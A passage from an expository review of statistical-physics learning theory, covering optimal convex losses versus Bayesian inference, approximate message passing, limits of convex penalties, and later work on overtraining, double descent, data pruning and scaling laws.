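The inversion works, and both functions are convex, when the signal and noise distributions are log-concave.

Each formula takes the negative log probability used in MAP inference, but first blurs the distribution with a Gaussian and afterwards applies the inverse of the Moreau envelope operation. For Gaussian noise of variance v, the two steps cancel. Blurring with a Gaussian of variance q turns x²/(2v) into x²/(2(v + q)), which is the Moreau envelope of x²/(2v), so inverting the envelope returns the original function. MAP is then already optimal, and with a Gaussian signal it is the tuned ridge regression of the previous section. For a Laplace distribution the steps do not cancel, and the result is a version of |x| with a rounded corner.

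The amount of rounding depends on α. When α is large, q_s and q_d are small and the optimal functions approach the MAP choices. As α falls towards zero, q_d grows without limit, the blur hides the shape of the signal distribution, and the best penalty becomes quadratic regardless of that shape. If the SNR is high, the loss becomes quadratic too, because q_s approaches the signal variance, which is much larger than the noise. The optimal estimator in this regime, the hardest statistically, is then ridge regression, which is the simplest to compute.

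The benefit is greatest between these extremes. Advani and Ganguli simulated a Laplace signal with Laplace noise of the same variance, with √(NP) = 250 and 20 trials. Three methods reached the same accuracy, 40 percent of the signal's variance unexplained, at different measurement densities:

| Method | α needed to leave 0.4 unexplained |
|---|---|
| Optimal loss and penalty | about 1.7 |
| Tuned ridge regression | about 2.1 |
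| MAP | about 2.2 |

The paper's headline figure, a saving of about 20 percent in data, comes from this case and applies only to one pair of distributions at one level of accuracy. MAP also does slightly worse than ridge regression here, even though it uses the full distributions and ridge uses only their variances. MAP returns the peak of the posterior, which can be far from the mean with so few data.

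For the optimal method, the two prediction errors have simple forms:

$$\mathcal E^{\text{gen}}=\langle\epsilon^2\rangle+q_s,\qquad \mathcal E^{\text{train}}=\langle\epsilon^2\rangle-q_\epsilon$$

Here q_ε is the average squared error in estimating the noise values of the training data. Fitting noise as if it were signal lowers the training error by this amount. The first relation holds for every method, but the second depends on the noise estimate being a posterior mean. With MAP, the training error need not fall as α decreases, so overfitting does not always produce an unusually small training error.

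### Two algorithms with the same answer

Computing the posterior mean of all the weights directly requires an integral over P dimensions, and numerical integration takes time that grows exponentially with P. Surprisingly, a convex minimization, which a computer can do quickly, gives an equally good answer. *An equivalence between high dimensional Bayes optimal inference and M-estimation* (Advani and Ganguli, NIPS 2016) explains the agreement by comparing two algorithms.

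Both are forms of approximate message passing (AMP). Each starts with a guess for the weights and repeats two corrections. The first compares the predicted outputs with the measured ones and shifts the weights to reduce the mismatch. The second adjusts each weight separately, using the penalty or the signal distribution. The algorithms differ in how they make these corrections:

| Correction | AMP for minimizing a loss and penalty | AMP for the Bayesian integral |
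|---|---|---|
| From the data | gradient step on the loss's Moreau envelope | gradient step on the negative log of the blurred likelihood |
| To each weight | proximal step on the penalty | posterior mean given a noisy reading |

If the loss and penalty have the optimal forms, the corresponding steps are identical. The amount of blur changes with each iteration, so at first the matching loss and penalty change too. Once the Bayesian algorithm settles, the blur is constant and defines a single convex problem. The weights the algorithm settles on also solve that problem.

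AMP also carries over a memory term from the previous iteration. This term cancels the correlations that repeated use of the same input matrix would otherwise create between the current guess and the data. The error in each weight's reading therefore stays Gaussian, and two scalar equations can track its variance. When the algorithm converges, these become the equations for q_s and q_d above. The derivation thus recovers the optimal loss and penalty without a search over all possible functions.

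It also extends them to outputs that are not a linear function plus noise, such as whether a neuron fires (y = 1) or stays silent (y = 0). In its example, the probability of y = 1 is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x·s⁰)) and the weights have a Laplace distribution. In simulations with √(NP) near 250, the optimal convex method had a clearly smaller error than MAP, especially at low α, and its error matched the prediction for Bayesian inference. *Sharp Guarantees and Optimal Performance for Inference in Binary and Gaussian-Mixture Models* later derived limits on how well any convex loss can perform for two-valued outputs. When the two classes are Gaussian clusters, least squares is the best convex loss.

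Advani and Ganguli call their derivation heuristic. They obtained both algorithms by approximating belief propagation, which passes probabilities between variables, and they assumed that each algorithm solves its intended problem. Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari had already proved that the scalar equations describe how this kind of algorithm behaves under mild conditions. But for dense input matrices, nobody had proved that the Bayesian version reaches the posterior mean.

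Mathematicians soon filled much of this gap. In 2016, Reeves and Pfister proved the formula for the Bayesian error with Gaussian noise. Jean Barbier and colleagues proved it independently and then extended it to nonlinear outputs. Celentano and Montanari (2019), in *Fundamental Barriers to High-Dimensional Regression with Convex Penalties*, compared the Bayesian error with the best that a convex penalty can achieve. They proved that, with Gaussian inputs and noise and a log-concave signal, convex penalties come arbitrarily close to the Bayesian error at almost every measurement density.

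### Signals with several likely values

Most sparse signals do not have log-concave distributions, though sparse signals are the usual reason for using a convex penalty such as the Lasso's. A distribution with a spike at zero and a few large values is not log-concave, and neither is one with several separate peaks. Advani and Ganguli left open how large the gap between the best convex estimator and Bayesian inference is in such cases, and Celentano and Montanari showed that it can be very large.

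In one simulation by Celentano and Montanari, 70 percent of the weights are 0, 15 percent are 0.2 and 15 percent are 1, up to a common scale. There are 2,000 unknowns and 740 noiseless measurements, so α = 0.37. The convex method is given the exact list of values but not their order. It searches for a solution in the smallest convex set that contains every possible ordering, which is the tightest convex version of the problem. Bayes-AMP, which is AMP with the true signal distribution, recovered every weight in 495 of 500 runs. The convex method never recovered them all, and its median error was 17 percent of the signal's variance. A better convex penalty would not have helped much. Celentano and Montanari proved a lower bound on the error for a broad class of convex penalties that treat all weights alike, and here it is 18 percent in the limit of large P.

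The failure comes from the slope of the posterior mean. The proximal map of a convex function has a slope of at most 1, but the slope of the posterior mean is the posterior variance divided by q_d, which can exceed 1. For example, if every weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the posterior mean for a reading x is tanh(x/q_d), whose slope at zero is 1/q_d. When q_d is below 1, this slope exceeds 1, so no convex penalty can reproduce the posterior mean.

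This also shows that convex methods can sometimes match Bayesian inference without a log-concave signal. Celentano and Montanari proved that, with Gaussian noise, the match occurs exactly when the signal distribution is log-concave after blurring by the noise level of the Bayesian solution. For weights of ±1, this means q_d ≥ 1. If the noise variance is also 1, q_d falls to 1 at about α = 1.45. The best convex penalty is as good as Bayesian inference up to that density. It does worse beyond it because, with more data, the readings become precise enough to distinguish the two values, and only a non-convex method can fully exploit this.

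In another example, 80 percent of the weights are zero and the rest are +1 or −1. At α = 0.45, the best convex penalty does as well as Bayes-AMP, but both can be much less accurate than the true posterior mean. At α = 0.75, Bayes-AMP matches the posterior mean at every noise level, and the convex method is less accurate. Celentano and Montanari conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat Bayes-AMP in noisy problems of this kind. They support the conjecture with a theorem showing that no algorithm in one large family can do so.

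Optimization can still be useful outside the convex case. *Mean-field variational inference with the TAP free energy* (2023) studies the TAP free energy, a function from spin-glass physics whose inputs describe each weight's posterior distribution. One of its local minima gives these distributions correctly in the high-dimensional limit, which provides calibrated uncertainties as well as the mean. The function is convex in a large region around that minimum but may not be convex elsewhere, so the lower bound for convex penalties does not apply.

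### Recovery without noise

The 2016 theory also gives a condition for perfect recovery from fewer measurements than unknowns. For any convex method, Advani and Ganguli derive the bound q_s ≥ 1/(αJ[ε_{q_s}] + J[s⁰]). Without measurement noise, the blurred noise is a pure Gaussian of variance q_s, so J[ε_{q_s}] = 1/q_s. Rearranging gives

$$q_s\geq\frac{1-\alpha}{J[s^0]}$$

When α is below 1, the error can be zero only if the signal's Fisher information is infinite. A sparse signal meets this condition because its distribution has a spike at zero, but a Laplace signal does not, even though the Lasso penalty is its MAP penalty. At α = 0.5, the bound implies that at least 25 percent of a Laplace signal's variance stays unexplained. The exact equations give 46 percent, only slightly better than the 50 percent for ridge regression.

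A lower bound on the error can only show that infinite Fisher information is necessary for perfect recovery, but the preprint calls it "sufficient." Weights spread evenly over an interval are a counterexample. Their Fisher information is infinite because their probability density jumps at the ends of the interval. But with fewer equations than unknowns, a region of weight vectors fits the data equally well, and no method can identify the correct one. Even for sparse signals, L1 minimization succeeds only above the critical measurement density described in the 2013 review.

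### When the distributions are unknown

The optimal loss and penalty depend on the distributions of signal and noise, which a scientist rarely knows. Advani and Ganguli suggest treating the formulas as a family of smoothed functions and choosing the amount of smoothing by cross-validation, which compares prediction errors on held-out data. The elastic net, which adds a quadratic term to the Lasso penalty, resembles one member of such a family. For sparse signals, they propose starting from the closest log-concave distribution, but they did not test either idea.

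Statisticians have since made more progress on the loss than on this combined problem. In the classical setting with few unknowns, they can estimate the best convex loss from the data without knowing the noise distribution. For Cauchy noise, which is not log-concave, that loss is roughly quadratic near zero and linear further out. The estimate it gives is at least 87 percent as efficient as ML with the true distribution. At fixed α the task is harder because the residuals mix noise with errors in the weights. Bayesian inference is also not guaranteed to be optimal when it assumes the wrong distributions. *Performance of Bayesian linear regression* (2021) analyses this mismatched case and notes that much less is known about it than about inference with the correct model.

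## What later learning theory took from this work, 2017 to 2026

The work that follows most directly from the 2016 theory concerns neural networks, which often have far more parameters than training examples. VGG, a network that recognizes objects in photographs, has 155 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million images, so its α is about 0.008. It still classifies new images well. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, looked for an explanation in how such networks train. They cite the 2013 review for the high-dimensional regime. They take the error of ridge regression from the 2016 papers, along with the result that no method beats it when signal and noise are Gaussian.

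Advani and Saxe use the same regression model, with independent Gaussian inputs, but replace the exact minimization with gradient descent. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the training error, so the error of the estimate now depends on how long training lasts.

### How training time affects the error

Along each eigenvector of XᵀX, gradient descent on the squared error proceeds independently of the other directions. If the weights start at zero, the average squared error in a direction with eigenvalue ℓ after training time t is

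$$\langle s^2\rangle e^{-2\ell t}+\frac{\langle\epsilon^2\rangle}{\ell}\left(1-e^{-\ell t}\right)^2$$

The first term is signal that the weights have not yet learned, and it shrinks with time. The second is noise that the weights have fitted, and it grows towards ⟨ε²⟩/ℓ. The weights learn slowly in directions with small eigenvalues and end up with the largest errors there. Suppose the signal variance is 1 and the SNR is 5. In a direction with ℓ = 1, the final error is 0.2. With ℓ = 0.01, the error is 0.95 at t = 5, about 8 at t = 100 and 20 at t = 1,000. If ℓ is exactly zero, the weights never move in that direction, so the error stays at 1. Advani and Saxe call these directions the frozen subspace.

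Overtraining, a rise in test error as training continues, therefore comes from eigenvalues that are small but not zero. It is worst at α = 1, where the gap between zero and the other eigenvalues closes. With the amount of data fixed, adding parameters beyond that point helps because the extra directions are frozen and cannot absorb noise, and because the smallest nonzero eigenvalue rises again, to 0.47 at α = 0.1.

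Stopping training early is a remedy. In a single direction, the best time to stop is ln(1 + ℓ·SNR)/ℓ, which gives exactly the same error as tuned ridge regression. Training has to stop in all directions at once, but this adds little error. At an SNR of 5, the error with the best common stopping time is within 3 percent of the ridge error, and the gap is largest near α = 1.

The result depends on small initial weights. Weights in the frozen directions never change, so if the initial weights vary as much as the true ones, the error in those directions doubles. Advani and Saxe also analyse deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several successive weight matrices, building on exact solutions that Saxe, James McClelland and Ganguli published in 2014. When the weights start small, the whole network follows the same equations as the single-layer model, except for one shared number that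 sets the speed of learning. That number is small at first, so the small initial weights that improve accuracy also delay training.

### Experiments with nonlinear networks

To test whether this carries over to nonlinear networks, Advani and Saxe generated data from a "teacher" network with 15 inputs, 30 hidden units and random weights. They trained "student" networks of many sizes on 300 of its outputs, with noise added at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. In one set of experiments, they left the students' first layer random and trained only the output weights, which is close to linear regression. In another, they trained both layers.

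| Layers trained | Size with the worst overtraining | Size that does well with early stopping | Best size after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | about 300 hidden units | 16,326, the largest tested | about 60 |
| Both | about 19 hidden units, or 300 weights | 34,430 | about 5 |

Overtraining peaks where the number of trainable weights equals the number of examples, as the linear theory predicts. With early stopping and only the output layer trained, a student more than 500 times the size of its teacher does best. Without early stopping, small students do best at this noise level. When the data are cleaner, larger networks can do well without early stopping. The student with 16,326 hidden units had the lowest error at an SNR of 10 even after long training, though smaller networks did better at an SNR of 0.01.

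Advani and Saxe argue that successful deep networks usually work with clean data and α below 1, where larger networks don't generalize worse. Their evidence from real data is limited. They trained networks to tell 7s from 9s using 1,024 MNIST images, and the largest, with 1,740 hidden units, did best. But they stopped after 5,000 passes through the data, compared with at least 75,000 in the other experiments, which left less time for overtraining.

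In the published version, Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) explain why the peak appears even when the labels contain no noise. A student with too few units cannot reproduce its teacher exactly, and the part it misses acts like noise on the labels. In the simulations, this part shrinks until the student has as many units as there are examples. Beyond that point, further gains come mainly from the widening gap between zero and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

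### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in a 2019 paper, after observing it in several methods, including neural networks and random forests. Physicists had already shown in the 1990s that the error of least-squares classifiers peaks at α = 1 and falls on either side, and Robert Duin later found similar curves in real data. Advani and Saxe's 2017 curves also show the peak and the improvement beyond it.

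Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived both descents rigorously for linear regression. When α is below 1, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Hastie and colleagues study the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent reaches if it starts from zero. For inputs with independent entries and slightly more than four finite moments, its error per weight is

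$$q_s=(1-\alpha)\langle s^2\rangle+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\langle\epsilon^2\rangle\qquad(\alpha<1)$$

The first term is signal in the directions that the data do not probe. The second is fitted noise, which diverges at α = 1 and falls as parameters are added. At an SNR of 5, the fraction of the signal's variance left unexplained is:

| α | Least squares (smallest weights if α < 1) | Tuned ridge regression |
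|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.40 |
| 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The 2016 *Physical Review X* paper gives the whole ridge column and the least-squares values for α above 1, so it includes the peak and its removal by a tuned penalty. It does not include the second descent, because its minimization without a penalty has no unique solution when α is below 1.

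The table also shows that large models are not necessarily best even when there is a second descent. The error reaches a second minimum of 0.69 near α = 0.55, far above the 0.20 at α = 2, and then rises again. Hastie and colleagues find that large models can do best when the data have more structure. In one example, a few hidden variables determine the output, and every input is a noisy reading of them. Each added input gives more information about the same variables, so the error can keep falling as the model grows. The best ridge penalty for a very large model in this setting is zero, whereas a tuned penalty always helps when the inputs are independent.

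Other work on training dynamics comes from the older physics of learning rather than the regression theory. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, which Advani and Saxe co-wrote, proves equations that physicists had derived heuristically for networks that see each example only once. Overtraining cannot occur because no example repeats, but larger student networks still end with a higher error when only the first layer trains and everything else is equal. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* also reduces training on fresh examples to a few order parameters, such as the overlap between student and teacher weights.

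### Choosing which examples to learn from

Ganguli returned to the replica method in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022), a study of training data on which he was joint senior author. In many applications, test error falls as a power of the number of training examples, a pattern known as a neural scaling law. The power is often small. For one large language model it was 0.095, so halving the loss would take about 1,500 times as much data. Sorscher and colleagues asked whether selecting examples carefully could make error fall faster.

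Their theory uses a student perceptron that learns from a teacher perceptron. A third perceptron, the probe, first ranks the examples from hardest to easiest by their distance from its own decision boundary, with the closest ranked hardest. The student then trains only on a chosen fraction f of the examples, usually the hardest.

Sorscher and colleagues follow Gardner's calculation. They compute the volume of student weight vectors that classify every selected example correctly by at least a margin κ, and raise κ until only one vector remains. Under replica symmetry, three order parameters describe the outcome: κ, the student's overlap with the teacher, and its overlap with the probe. The test error is the angle between student and teacher divided by π. Selection complicates the older calculation because the examples no longer have a Gaussian distribution along the probe's direction.

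Selection can beat a power law because it can keep every example informative. Suppose the data so far have narrowed the teacher's boundary to a wedge of angle ε. A new example is informative only if it falls inside the wedge, since all remaining candidates give the same label elsewhere. A random example falls inside with probability proportional to ε, and each one that does cuts ε by a constant fraction on average. The error therefore falls at a rate proportional to ε², which gives ε ∝ 1/α. If every example falls inside the wedge, the rate is proportional to ε and the error falls exponentially. The replica calculation is consistent with this, since with the best choice of f, each example keeps supplying about one nat of information (1.44 bits), however many the student has already seen.

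This exponential improvement holds at every size only under two conditions. First, f must shrink as the selected set grows, so the original collection must grow much faster than the set used for training. If f is fixed, the error eventually returns to the ordinary 1/α law. Second, the probe's boundary must nearly match the teacher's, which is the boundary the student has to learn. If the two are 10° apart, the probe misclassifies 5.6 percent of examples, and with abundant data there is no benefit in keeping less than 24 percent of the examples. At 20° the limit is 46 percent.

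The theory also predicts that the best examples to keep depend on how much data there is. Hard examples are best when data is abundant because they locate the boundary precisely, but with little data they lead to overfitting, and it is better to keep the easy ones. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Earlier experiments had probably missed it because they started with large data sets.

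In further tests on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers and on the much larger ImageNet collection, error fell faster than a power law over the range they tried. The practical savings varied widely:

- A network already trained on a large version of ImageNet needed only 10 percent of CIFAR-10 to match the result of fine-tuning on all of it.
- Training on half of ImageNet was enough to match full training when the network then learned CIFAR-10.
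- For ImageNet itself, the best of ten ways to rank examples allowed the removal of only about 20 percent of the images without loss of accuracy.

One of the best rankings needed no labels. It grouped the images into clusters and treated those far from any cluster centre as hard.

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) reports a less favourable result: performance dropped sharply when methods that score individual examples kept 30 percent of the data or less. It concludes that such methods cannot beat the power law in this range. This is compatible with the perceptron theory, which predicts a limit for any imperfect ranking. But the exponential law depends on keeping ever smaller fractions of the data, so these methods fail where selection would have to work best.

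Sorscher and colleagues took mostly methods from the earlier papers. They cite the 2013 review as one of several introductions to the statistical mechanics of learning, along with a 2020 review of deep learning by Yasaman Bahri, Ganguli and others. They cite neither 2016 paper. Their equations reduce to the classical ones for a perceptron when f = 1.

### Networks that learn their own features

Regression theory applies most directly to neural networks in the lazy regime, where training barely changes the weights. A very wide network is in this regime if its weights start fairly large. Its output is then nearly a linear function of the weight changes, so the network behaves like a regression on fixed features, and α again controls its error. Advani and colleagues (2020) note that networks often perform better when their features change during training, but that the linear description can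 then fail completely. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) describes the mathematical theory of scaling laws as still largely confined to linear models and lazy networks.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to extend this work. One of their ideas, that many sharp transitions can add up to a power law, has a simple precedent in the 2013 review, where the true directions in noisy data emerge from PCA one after another, each at its own threshold. For noise of variance 1, a direction with extra variance v emerges at α = 1/v², where α is the number of samples per dimension. Suppose the k-th direction has extra variance 1/k². It then emerges at α = k⁴, and the extra variance in the directions still hidden totals about 1/k. The undetected variance therefore falls as α^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

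*Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* studies a two-layer network learning a target that combines several features of the input in a hierarchy. It derives the order in which the network learns the features, the plateaus in its error and the resulting scaling law from one mechanism. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) presents another solvable model of this type. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) addresses the same question for networks whose width grows in proportion to the size of the input. Like the 2016 papers, it uses Bayesian inference as the standard of comparison.

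Exact solutions become harder to use as the networks become more realistic. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) argues that existing theories of feature learning are too complex to give intuitive scaling laws. It instead proposes a heuristic that lists plausible patterns of learned features, estimates how improbable each is under the network's random initial weights, and selects the most favourable. The heuristic estimates how much data a network needs but does not give exact error values.

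Even the models that include feature learning simplify deep networks heavily. The hierarchical theory covers two-layer networks and a target function chosen to keep the mathematics tractable. Advani and Saxe's only results for deeper networks are for linear ones, and they left open whether the small initial weights that help accuracy would make very deep nonlinear networks too slow to train.
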